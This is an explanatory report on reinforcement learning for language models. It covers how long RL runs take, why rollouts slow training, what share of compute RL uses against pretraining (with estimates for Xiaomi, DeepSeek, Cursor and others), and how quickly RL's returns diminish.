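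The steps also seem to have become slower. 爱范儿's *罗福莉也学雷军玩直播！小米新模型训练首次公开，一小时狂烧20万* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, recorded a cost of $806,349 for Pro at step 12. That is about $67,000 per step, and the other 18 steps must have averaged about $101,000. If the hourly rate stayed the same, the average step went from a little over three hours to nearly five. Flash's cost per step rose proportionally more, from about $21,000 for the first 17 steps to $38,000 for the rest.

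Longer rollouts probably slowed the later steps, because the models' token counts generally rose along with their scores. Interruptions may also have added time. Either way, multiplying the duration of an early step by the number of steps would have underestimated the length of the whole run.

### Why a step takes hours

A model writes a rollout one token at a time, so adding processors does little to speed up a single rollout. Xiaomi's public service produces about 134 tokens per second, according to figures Franzen cites. At that speed, 130,000 tokens take 16 minutes, and a million tokens, the longest text the model can handle, take about two hours. Part of a rollout is tool output, which the model reads much faster than it writes. But training systems usually run many rollouts on the same processors, so each may proceed more slowly than it would for a customer.

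Tool use adds waiting time, because when the model compiles a program or runs tests, it cannot continue until the result comes back. Xiaomi's software moves a waiting rollout's stored data out of the processors' fast memory during these pauses to make room for active rollouts. This keeps the processors busy but does not make the tests finish sooner.

Rollouts vary widely between tasks. When Xiaomi compared 25 sources of training tasks, the average rollout took 66 times as long in the slowest source as in the fastest, and the number of tokens varied by a factor of 90.

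In the simplest kind of RL run, the software waits for every rollout in the batch before it updates the weights. If nearly all the rollouts finish within 20 minutes but a few take three hours, the update cannot begin for three hours, and most of the processors are idle for most of that time. Grading comes next, and then the update, which for Pro meant processing about three billion tokens.

### Starting the next update before every rollout finishes

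Asynchronous training avoids most of this waiting. The software updates the weights as soon as enough rollouts have finished, even if others are still running. In many systems, one group of processors generates rollouts while another trains the model.

Xiaomi combined this with partial rollouts. When a batch was full, its software interrupted the unfinished rollouts, updated the weights, and let the updated model continue them from where they had stopped. A three-hour rollout could therefore span an update without delaying it.

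Resuming a rollout after a weight update takes extra computation. The model stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed, but those results depend on the weights, so it has to process that text again before it can continue. Xiaomi chose a large batch partly to reduce this repeated work, since a larger batch means fewer updates for the same number of rollouts.

The other drawback is staleness. A resumed rollout may contain text from several versions of the model, and by the time the software trains on it, even the newest part may come from out-of-date weights. Xiaomi set the staleness at four, which normally means a rollout can be up to four updates behind. At Pro's average speed, four updates take about 17 hours. The ratio in the loss formula makes older rollouts usable, but only while the two versions of the model behave fairly similarly.

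Developers have to choose how stale a rollout can be and still be used for training. A strict limit wastes long rollouts that have already used a lot of computing time, while a loose one trains the model on behaviour it may no longer show. Miles, an open-source training system described by LMSYS (2026), lets users set their own rules for keeping, retrying or rejecting each rollout. It can also test checkpoints on a separate set of processors, so the run does not have to stop for evaluation. The results may arrive several steps late, and Miles records which checkpoint they belong to.

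Asynchronous training can also distort the mixture of tasks. If the software took the first 25,000 rollouts to finish, quick tasks would fill the batch and the model would get little practice at slow ones. Xiaomi therefore set a quota for each task source and started more rollouts from the slower sources.

The adjustment can be large. Suppose two sources must each supply 100 usable groups per step. Groups from the first take ten minutes and half are usable, so the software has to start 200. Groups from the second take an hour and a quarter of them are usable, so it has to start 400. The second source needs twice as many groups, and each runs six times as long, so 12 times as many must run at once.

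Xiaomi also sped up text generation by having a small draft model predict the next few tokens and the large model check them in a single pass. Xiaomi trained the draft model on rollouts from early in the RL process so that its predictions would suit the tasks. The runs of tokens that the large model accepted were on average 31 per cent longer than with the company's previous method.

Batch size affects the speed of a run even on the same hardware. A processor has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each new token, and a single read can serve many rollouts at once. A larger batch can therefore raise the number of rollouts per hour, but it saves time only if the model doesn't need too many more of them to reach the same score. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, tested this at Tencent by training a 30-billion-weight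 model on mathematics problems. Larger batches cut the time needed to reach a target score by up to 29 per cent, provided that the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, rose with the square root of the batch size. When they doubled the batch without changing the learning rate, the model needed 67 per cent more rollouts and the run took longer. Even with the adjustment, the pattern held only up to 8,192 rollouts per step. Xiaomi used three times as many, but with different tasks and a different method of updating the weights. It chose that method because the more common one, which Li and colleagues used, became less efficient in Xiaomi's tests as batches grew.

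### Crashes and restarts

Both of Xiaomi's runs stopped several times. The most common infrastructure fault was a type of memory error on the processors. The Pro run also had to restart after step 14, when a network problem cut off the grader. The Flash run restarted between steps 15 and 16 because the software managing its cybersecurity tasks had failed.

The training system itself caused other crashes. Short rollouts finish first after a start, so the system initially underestimated how long the rest would be, started too many at once and ran out of memory. During one part of the update, a group of processors received more than 30 times the average number of tokens and also ran out of memory. Late in Flash's run, longer rollouts produced more data than the host computers could hold.

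A crash delays training by more than the length of the outage. Normally, thousands of rollouts are already under way when a new step begins, but after a restart there may be none. Xiaomi found that collecting the first batch after a restart took about 1.8 times as long as later ones. To shorten this delay, it reused some completed rollouts from slow tasks in that first step, as long as they were not too old.

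Some problems slow a run without stopping it. MiMo-V2.6-Pro divides much of its network into sections called experts. Each layer that uses experts has 384 of them, and a component called the router sends every token to eight. In one run, Xiaomi let RL change the router along with the other weights. Over the first 20 steps, the load on the busiest expert in one layer rose from 6 to 16 times the average, and 22 per cent of the experts ended up with almost no load. An imbalance like this gives some processors much more work than others. Xiaomi then kept the router fixed, and the load stayed steady.

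The reported six days exclude that abandoned run, which lasted at least 20 steps. They also exclude most of the preparation, since the head of the MiMo team said the team had spent nearly six months studying how far RL could scale.

### Published run times

Few developers say how long their RL runs take. The table combines figures from DeepSeek and Xiaomi with figures from two 2026 research papers on much smaller models or smaller experiments.

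| Run | Duration | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, published 2025 | 198 hours | Stated by DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek-R1, published 2025 | About 80 hours | Stated by DeepSeek |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 2026 | Under 144 hours; probably about 127 | Xiaomi's figure, reported by Franzen; estimate from cost |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash, 2026 | Under 144 hours; probably about 81 | Xiaomi's figure, reported by Franzen; estimate from cost |
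| Four runs in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, 2026 | 19.6 to 23.6 hours | Stated in the paper |
| Single runs in *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs*, 2026 | About 12 to 24 hours | Stated in the paper |

All of these runs took between half a day and a little over eight days, so none of them lasted even two weeks.

The runs took similar amounts of time but differed greatly in scale. At an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, R1-Zero's run on 512 processors would have cost about $200,000. Pro's run cost 13 times as much but finished sooner, because Xiaomi spread the work over thousands of processors. A developer with enough hardware can make an RL run much bigger without making it longer, at least until slow rollouts and batch-size limits interfere.

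The number of steps is also a poor guide to how long a run takes. Even if the 1,700 steps of DeepSeek-R1's final RL stage had taken all 80 hours of its training, each would have averaged less than three minutes, compared with more than four hours for Xiaomi's Pro. DeepSeek's tasks were mostly questions the model could answer in a single response, while Xiaomi's often required long sessions with tools.

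The table leaves out the largest American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which do not appear to have published run times for their reasoning models. Cursor has not given the length of Composer's main RL runs either. These companies may run RL for much longer than DeepSeek or Xiaomi. The tenfold increase in training compute from o1 to o3 could have come from training for ten times as many days, using ten times as many processors, or some combination of the two.

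## How much training compute goes to reinforcement learning

Estimates of RL compute range from less than 0.01 per cent to more than 100 per cent of the compute used to pretrain the same model. Developers' methods do differ that much, but the estimates also differ in what they include.

### Share of what?

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on research compute in a year: $16 million on pretraining a model, $4 million on that model's RL run, and $80 million on experiments and models it never releases. The RL run costs 25 per cent as much as pretraining, which makes it 20 per cent of the model's training cost and 4 per cent of the research budget. If $10 million of the experiments are tests of RL methods, RL's share of the budget including those tests is 14 per cent.

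RL's share of training compute also depends on the unit. FLOP measure calculations, while GPU-hours and dollars measure how long a developer occupied the hardware. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) counts eight FLOP per weight for each RL token, the usual six for training on it plus two for generating it in a rollout.

RL's share of training depends on whether it is measured by hardware cost or FLOP. Xiaomi spent slightly more on generating rollouts for MiMo-V2.6-Pro than on updating the weights, partly because a processor producing text one token at a time reaches only a small fraction of its theoretical speed. This fraction is called utilisation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, assume utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining. For RL,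 they give 5 to 20 per cent in the main text and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix. With either RL range, RL's share is larger in GPU-hours or dollars than in FLOP.

### DeepSeek's hours and an estimate that was too high

DeepSeek has published GPU-hours for both pretraining and RL. R1-Zero's RL run took about 100,000 hours. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts this at 3.75 per cent of the compute used to pretrain V3. R1 took 41,000 hours, or 1.5 per cent, and the two models together took 147,000 hours, or 5.5 per cent.

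Before DeepSeek published those hours, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI had estimated that R1's RL took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million, or 20 per cent of pretraining. His estimate is much higher than the published figures, even in the same units. At $2 per GPU-hour, $1 million pays for 500,000 hours, five times what R1-Zero used and twelve times what R1 used. Even spread over all 147,000 hours, 6 × 10²³ FLOP would have required each GPU to perform more than 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is above its theoretical limit in 16-bit arithmetic.

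The error most likely came from Erdil's assumption that DeepSeek had generated about 2 trillion tokens. At eight FLOP per token for each of the 37 billion weights in use, that gives almost exactly his total. R1-Zero's training hours would have been enough for fewer than 400 billion tokens, even at 30 per cent utilisation, which is a generous assumption for RL. The estimate was reasonable given the information available, and Epoch had warned that it was uncertain, but it shows that outside estimates can be far off even for a developer that publishes more than most.

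### Models with very small RL stages

Nvidia used 140,000 GPU-hours on RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, nearly the same as DeepSeek's total for R1 and R1-Zero, but Epoch AI put the run at less than 1 per cent of pretraining compute. Nvidia started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose pretraining took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 13 times as much as DeepSeek-V3's. The percentage can therefore be low because the base model took a lot of compute to pretrain, even when the RL run is not small.

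Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning had a small reinforcement-learning stage of 90 steps, each with 64 problems and eight attempts per problem. Epoch assumed 10,000 tokens per attempt, which gives about 460 million tokens in total and less than 0.01 per cent of the pretraining compute.

Both models scored well on benchmarks, but they learned to reason partly from other developers' models. Before RL, Nvidia fine-tuned its model on data from DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft used data from OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek and OpenAI had already done the RL behind that data, so the percentages are a poor guide to how much compute it takes to build a leading reasoning model without such help.

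The Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that post-training its openly published 32-billion-weight model took about nine days, including supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RL. The institute ran each stage several times to find good settings because there is less theory to guide RL than pretraining. Pretraining still used most of the GPU-hours, while post-training and repeated tests of checkpoints used a share the institute calls non-trivial.

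### Tenfold increases at OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI has said how much training compute grew for its reasoning models, but not what share of it went to reinforcement learning (RL). In April 2025, it announced a tenfold increase in training compute for o3 under a heading about scaling RL. The launch livestream showed a chart of AIME scores for o1 and o3, with o3 at ten times o1's compute.

The chart does not specify which compute it shows. Epoch AI argued that it must be RL compute, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart had about one ten-thousandth of the compute of the final o3 and still scored around 25 per cent. If the chart showed total training compute, a model with so little could hardly have solved any of the problems, and OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 on barely pretrained models.

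A tenfold increase is consistent with either a low or a high starting point. If o1's RL took 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, o3's took 10 per cent, but if o1's took 10 per cent, o3's took as much as pretraining. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that spending on RL was still small at every company. He said that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains, and that companies were working to reach hundreds of millions and then billions. He was presumably guessing about other companies' spending, as Epoch noted, but his remarks make a low starting point more likely.

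xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a stronger claim three months after o3's release. According to xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), it ran RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 processors. The run used more than ten times as much compute as before, and xAI had made its training six times as compute-efficient. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, gives the comparison as ten times the RL compute of Grok 3.

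"Pretraining scale" could mean equal GPU-hours, equal FLOP, or just a similar number of processors. Equal GPU-hours would give RL well under half of the total FLOP, because its utilisation is lower. R&D World reported that Musk said at the launch that Grok 4 had received 100 times as much training as Grok 2, with a tenfold increase at each generation. But if RL had matched pretraining, and pretraining had stayed the same as for Grok 3, total training would only have about doubled from Grok 3, so Musk may have been counting something else. Also at the launch, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed ten times more RL compute than any rival, but rivals had not published the figures needed to check that.

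### Cursor passes the 100 per cent mark

Cursor was more explicit when it released its second coding model in February 2026. According to *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), Cursor scaled RL twentyfold on the same pretrained model as Composer 1 and used more compute for post-training than had been used to pretrain the base model. Cursor did not name the base model or state the unit. Post-training can include more than RL, so the claim does not quite show that RL alone used more compute than pretraining.

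For Composer 2, released in March, Cursor switched to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the final model's compute (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*, 2026). Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much compute as the base. For Composer 2.5, released in May and built on the same base, Cursor put its own share of the compute at 85 per cent, nearly six times as much as the base.

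These two figures include continued pretraining, in which a finished base model keeps learning to predict text, here mostly code. They show how much training a company can add to someone else's model, but RL could account for anywhere from a small fraction to nearly all of that training.

| Model | Compared with pretraining | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning, 2025 | Under 0.01% | RL, in FLOP; estimate by Epoch AI |
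| Llama-Nemotron Ultra, 2025 | Under 1% | RL, in FLOP; estimate by Epoch AI from Nvidia's GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 2025 | 3.75% | RL, in GPU-hours published by DeepSeek |
| Grok 4, 2025 | "Pretraining scale" | RL; unit not stated by xAI |
| Composer 1.5, 2026 | Over 100% | All post-training; unit not stated by Cursor |
| Composer 2, 2026 | About 300% | All of Cursor's training, including continued pretraining |
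| Composer 2.5, 2026 | About 570% | All of Cursor's training, including continued pretraining |

### A rough estimate for MiMo-V2.6-Pro

Xiaomi has not published RL's share for the model it released in September 2026, but *MiMo-V2.6* contains enough numbers for a rough calculation. The Pro model uses 42 billion weights per token and learned from 30 trillion tokens in pretraining:

6 × 42 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

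Its RL run cost $2.62 million. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that is 1.31 million GPU-hours. If each processor can do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and the software uses 30 per cent of that speed, the run took:

1.31 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The result is about 19 per cent of pretraining compute. The same method gives about 11 per cent for the smaller Flash model, which uses 15 billion weights per token and was trained on 48 trillion tokens.

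Utilisation of 30 per cent is plausible for pretraining, since DeepSeek-V3's published hours imply about 35 per cent, but too high for RL. The 19 per cent therefore works better as a comparison of costs. On the same assumptions, pretraining Pro would have cost about $14 million, and $2.62 million is 19 per cent of that regardless of utilisation during RL.

Xiaomi's token counts allow a more direct estimate in FLOP. Pro's 30 RL steps used 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens each, about 0.1 trillion in total, while pretraining used 30 trillion. Even if RL takes eight FLOP per weight per token and pretraining takes six, RL used only about 0.4 per cent as much compute as pretraining.

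| Method and assumption | RL compared with pretraining |
|---|---|
| Cost, at $2 per GPU-hour and 30% utilisation in pretraining | 19% |
| Cost, at $1.50 per GPU-hour | 25% |
| Cost, at $3 per GPU-hour | 12% |
| Cost, at 15% utilisation in pretraining | 9% |
| FLOP, at 10% utilisation in RL | 6% |
| FLOP, from the number of tokens | 0.4% |

The last figure is too low because it leaves out grading, discarded rollouts, text the model had to process again after an update, and the extra calculation very long texts require. But this omitted work would have to raise the total almost fiftyfold to bring the figure to 19 per cent. Most of the gap probably comes from processors running far below their theoretical speed. Cost is the more useful measure for planning a budget or schedule, since a processor waiting for a rollout to finish cannot be used for anything else.

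All six figures also leave out mid-training, the stage in which Xiaomi prepared the pretrained model for RL with examples of agents at work. Adding mid-training compute to the pretraining total would lower the figures somewhat.

### Why tenfold increases cannot continue

Multiplying RL compute by ten adds little to a developer's total training compute while RL is a small share of it. If pretraining takes 100 units of compute and RL takes 1, the increase raises the total from 101 to 110. If RL takes 20, the total rises from 120 to 300. Once RL matches pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100, and the developer needs a much larger computing budget.

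Epoch AI argued in 2025 that RL compute might catch up with the largest training runs within a year, and that progress in reasoning models might then slow down. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every four months, the time between OpenAI's releases of o1 and o3, it would grow a thousandfold in a year. The compute of the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, so the gap would shrink by a factor of about 250 annually. R1's estimated 6 × 10²³ FLOP was about 170 times smaller than the 10²⁶ of the largest runs, so RL would catch up in about 11 months. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as total compute.

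Epoch's overestimate of R1 hardly affects the forecast. If the true figure was a fifth of the estimate, catching up would take three or four months longer. The forecast depends far more on the assumption that RL compute would keep growing tenfold every few months, which Epoch based on a single jump. Epoch also warned that developers might run short of suitable problems before then. But better data and algorithms could keep progress fast even after compute growth slows.

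The evidence since then is mixed on whether RL has caught up with pretraining. According to xAI, RL for Grok 4 reached the scale of pretraining in July 2025, well ahead of Epoch's schedule. A month earlier, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that laboratories generally spent little on RL compared with pretraining. In September 2026, Xiaomi's RL still cost roughly a fifth as much as its pretraining.

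Cursor's models fit the expected slowdown better. After the twentyfold increase for Composer 1.5, the company's own training slightly less than doubled, from about three times the base model's compute in Composer 2 to nearly six times in Composer 2.5. Cursor said it had wanted to go much further but lacked the compute, so it turned to SpaceX for more. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a larger model that the two companies are training from scratch with ten times the total compute. But Cursor was limited by a budget far below those of the leading laboratories, so its slowdown is a small-scale version of the one Epoch predicted.

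OpenAI may have followed a similar path. According to SemiAnalysis, it built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months improved its models only through post-training and more RL. SemiAnalysis says OpenAI then fixed its pretraining problems and could scale up both pretraining and RL. OpenAI has not published the compute figures that would confirm this account.

Anthropic's share-offering documents give some idea of how fast total budgets are growing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, about five times as much as a year earlier. That growth is close to Epoch's fourfold rate and far below a thousandfold, though the estimate measures spending and includes employees' use of Claude.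 Epoch's arithmetic therefore still holds, but without several years of RL figures from one developer, outsiders can't tell when the slowdown began.

RL compute may also stop growing before it matches pretraining compute, if developers find that a different split gives better results. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) used small models to fit a formula that predicts performance from model size, pretraining tokens and RL compute. The formula gives the best split between the two stages for each total compute budget. RL's best share rose from about 20 per cent for models with 50 million weights to about 28 per cent for those with 680 million. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 1,500 times as many weights as the largest model in the study, so the upward trend is more informative than the percentages.

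Raising RL compute to the level of pretraining would affect the loop's speed as well as its cost. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took 54 days on 2,048 GPUs. An RL run that needed the same number of GPU-hours would take at least 54 days on the same machines, whereas R1-Zero took eight days on a quarter as many. To finish the larger run in a week or two, the developer would need several times as many GPUs and a way to keep them busy despite slow rollouts.

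### Final runs within the research budget

A model's final training run, including pretraining and RL, uses only a small part of its developer's research compute. Denain and Wu compared the compute for final runs with total research compute at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

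| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took the total from the listing documents and estimated the cost of the final runs from each model's FLOP, using ranges for utilisation and the price of a GPU-hour. They matched each spending period with models released one quarter later, because companies pay for a model's development before they release it.

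The percentages are imprecise. About 40 per cent of MiniMax's estimated final-run spending went on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the final-run share falls to about 12 per cent. That is a lower bound, because Denain and Wu removed the models' final runs but not the research behind them. Final runs also probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments tend to use processors less efficiently, with more failed jobs and idle time.

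Denain and Wu also considered whether companies behind the frontier spend a larger share on final runs because they can copy what already works. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

A final RL run probably uses a very small part of a company's research compute. If RL uses 19 per cent as much compute as pretraining, as estimated for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, it accounts for 16 per cent of the two stages combined. At a company that uses 10 per cent of its research compute for final runs, RL's share of all research compute would be 1.6 per cent. If RL used as much compute as pretraining, its share would still be only 5 per cent.

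RL's full share must be higher, because some of the experiments are also RL runs. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare RL methods, while their largest single run took 100,000. No company has published a similar breakdown for a commercial model. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides that pool between training, research and customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's training, research and internal use cost about $33 million a day in early 2026, more than twelve times the cost of MiMo-V2.6-Pro's entire RL run.

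## How much improvement more reinforcement learning buys

A run like Xiaomi's, which cost $2.62 million, is worth repeating only if the next one also improves the model. In published results, each extra unit of RL compute improves the model less than the one before. The results differ on how quickly the gains shrink, and most come from tests of mathematics or programming.

### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

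Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) makes the main case for poor returns. He compares RL compute with inference compute, which a model uses to answer a question and which increases mainly when the model writes a longer chain of reasoning. He concludes that matching the benefit of 100 times more inference compute takes about 10,000 times more RL compute.

The estimate rests on OpenAI's two graphs of o1's accuracy on AIME. One plots it against RL compute and the other against inference compute, on a logarithmic scale, where each equal distance multiplies the compute by the same factor. Ord reasons as follows:

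1. Each graph covers roughly a 100-fold range, or two tenfold increases.
2. Over that range, more inference raises accuracy from about 20 to 80 per cent, or 30 points per tenfold increase.
3. More RL raises it from about 33 to 66 per cent, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase.
4. The RL line is therefore about half as steep, and the same gain needs twice as many tenfold increases.
5. Going from 20 to 80 per cent takes two tenfold increases in inference (100 times) and four in RL (10,000 times).

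Step 4 rounds the numbers. At exactly 16.5 points per tenfold increase, a 60-point gain takes about 4,300 times more RL, so the 10,000 is an order-of-magnitude estimate. A chart from the launch of o3 is closer to 10,000, with accuracy on another version of AIME rising from about 26 to 88 per cent over four tenfold increases, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase.

Ord also checked the rule against finished models. If scaling RL is half as effective as scaling inference, ten times more RL should improve scores as much as about three times more inference. OpenAI gave o3 ten times o1's training compute, and o3 matched o1's scores with about a third as many tokens. GPT-5 achieved a similar reduction over o3 on tests of software repair and science questions. The GPT-5 comparison is weaker evidence because Ord infers the model's RL compute from the rule he is testing.

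Ord's argument depends on several assumptions. OpenAI left the compute figures off the original graphs, although a later version shows relative values. A straight line cannot continue past 100 per cent, and Ord thinks the graphs show the middle of an S-shaped curve. He also assumes that OpenAI's methods in 2024 and early 2025 are typical of RL on language models. His only evidence that this holds for other companies is that their models perform about as well as OpenAI's.

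His comparison with pretraining is rougher still. Two earlier estimates, one of them from board games, suggest that 1,000 times more inference improves performance about as much as 100 times more training. Combined with the RL rule, this implies that a gain like the one between successive GPT generations would take a million times more RL. Any error in either ratio carries over into the result.

Ord does not think the early spending on RL was a mistake. While RL was a small part of training costs, a tenfold increase added little to the total, and users got the same results with a third of the tokens. He expected one or two more such jumps after GPT-5, by which point RL would cost as much as pretraining.

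### Better methods, new skills and other tests

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that more inference is often the better use of compute for problems a model can already solve with enough inference. But the 10,000 figure comes from slopes estimated from a few points on a company's charts, and better methods can change the slope. In one published comparison, a newer RL method improved more than twice as fast as GRPO, although the comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3 did. Doubling the RL slope in Ord's calculation would make 100 times more RL compute as effective as 100 times more inference compute. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small part of the total cost.

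The slope may be shallow partly because rollouts get longer. Ord connects the poor returns to how little information a pass-or-fail grade provides. The slope flattens if the information per unit of compute keeps falling, which happens when the model writes more before each grade. If that information were low but constant, RL would need more compute at every point, but the slope would be the same. If rollout length grew in proportion to the number of steps, total compute would grow with the square of the steps, so 100 times the compute would allow only ten times as many steps. Shorter rollouts would then improve the returns. Xiaomi tried to limit the growth in rollout length by taking reward away from successful attempts that were much longer than others on the same task.

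Epoch AI also argues that RL lets models do tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference. Since o3, developers have put much of their effort into applying RL to new areas instead of pushing further in mathematics and coding, and AIME scores would not measure gains in the new areas.

How far the gains spread is uncertain. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord suggests that RL greatly improves the skills a developer trains but does little for others. He points to DeepMind's early agents for Atari video games, for which training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found wider benefits in the first reasoning models. Scores rose by more than 5 percentage points on most of the benchmarks it examined, and about a tenth showed essentially no improvement. Creative writing and guessing where a photograph was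 taken barely benefited. The analysis may overstate how widely the gains spread, because benchmarks favour tasks with checkable answers, which suit RL best.

The same analysis estimated that matching the gains on three mathematics and science tests would have taken around ten times as much pretraining, with a range from 1 to 100 times. The models had probably used less than 20 per cent more training compute. Epoch AI credited about half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking at the time of use. These two effects are hard to separate, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended thinking turned off, so some of the half credited to training came from longer answers. Ord used the same data and attributed most of the gain to longer reasoning.

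Longer reasoning gets cheaper over time. To solve about 27 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. The cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive. This reduces the running costs Ord describes, but it isn't evidence that more RL training is worth its cost.

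### A curve that levels off

OpenAI's charts show results without the experiments behind them. In October 2025, Khatri and colleagues published a controlled study of RL compute. They took a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems, set 1,000 of them aside as a test, and trained a model with 8 billion weights on the rest. Every 100 steps, the model attempted each test problem 16 times, and the researchers recorded the average pass rate. The results fitted a curve that rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off:

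R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after C units of RL compute, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain. B controls how steeply the curve rises around that point.

Take an invented model that starts at 20 per cent, has a ceiling of 60 per cent and reaches the midpoint after 10,000 GPU-hours.

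| GPU-hours | Pass rate if B = 1 (%) | Pass rate if B = 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.3 | 28.0 |
| 10,000 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 20,000 | 46.7 | 52.0 |
| 40,000 | 52.0 | 57.6 |
| 80,000 | 55.6 | 59.4 |
| 160,000 | 57.6 | 59.8 |

With B at 1, doubling the compute from 10,000 to 20,000 GPU-hours adds 6.7 points, while doubling it from 80,000 to 160,000 adds about 2. With B at 2, the second doubling adds less than half a point. Near the midpoint, the curve is almost a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so Ord's straight lines are compatible with a ceiling at higher compute.

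Khatri and colleagues then combined the best settings from their experiments into a method called ScaleRL and used the curve to forecast its results. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted the next 50,000. For a larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours matched the results up to 45,000. They excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours from the fits because the results were too erratic. From three repeats of a smaller run, they estimated that the ceiling was uncertain by about 2 percentage points either way.

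Some design choices changed the ceiling, while others mostly changed how quickly the model approached it.

| Choice | Effect in the study |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer | Raised the ceiling from 52 to 61% |
| A different loss formula | Raised the ceiling by a large margin over a common alternative |
| Larger batches | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
| Room for rollouts of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
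| A larger model | Much higher ceiling; beat the small model with a sixth of its RL compute |
| Generating rollouts continuously during updates | Much faster, similar ceiling |
| How the software averages losses and scales advantages | Mainly speed |

The arithmetic mattered because the programs that generate rollouts and train on them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the ratio in the loss formula. The effects of the design choices also overlap. When the researchers undid one choice at a time from the complete ScaleRL method, most versions reached a similar ceiling more slowly. For example, going back to the older loss formula lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77.

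Batch size and rollout length are hard to choose quickly, because the setting that looks best in a short trial can do worse in a long run. Fitting the curve helps with this choice. Most of the study's trials used no more than 16,000 GPU-hours, a sixth of the largest run.

The forecasts are for new problems from the same collection the model trained on. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tried to predict results in other subjects too. They trained a 14-billion-weight model for 200 steps, once on mathematics and once on mathematics with some programming. They fitted a straight line and an S-curve to the results, then continued training to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line than to the S-curve, but the mixed run levelled off, so the line increasingly overestimated its scores. Predictions for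 programming and planning tests were less reliable than those for mathematics.

Over the first 200 steps, the two shapes were often almost indistinguishable. A good fit to the early part of a run therefore does not prove that the curve's estimate of the ceiling is correct. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* mostly used straight lines for its small chess models because few of its runs were long enough to level off.

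### What Xiaomi's run bought

Xiaomi's results come from a much larger run on longer tasks. On DeepSWE, the test of long programming jobs, MiMo-V2.6-Pro rose from 58.4 to 72.6 per cent and Flash from 48.7 to 65.7, averaged over three attempts per task. Each model's failure rate fell by about a third. Flash finished about 7 points above Pro's starting score, after a run that cost $850,000. For this kind of work, RL made up for Flash having little more than a third of Pro's active weights.

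These figures are Xiaomi's own, and *MiMo-V2.6* reports that the gains generally came with higher token counts, despite the penalties on long answers. Part of the improvement may therefore be the effect Ord describes, in which RL teaches a model to make good use of more inference. Measuring how large that part is would require comparing checkpoints at the same token count, but Xiaomi's graphs plot scores and tokens separately. Customers who pay by the token get a more capable model but pay more for each task.

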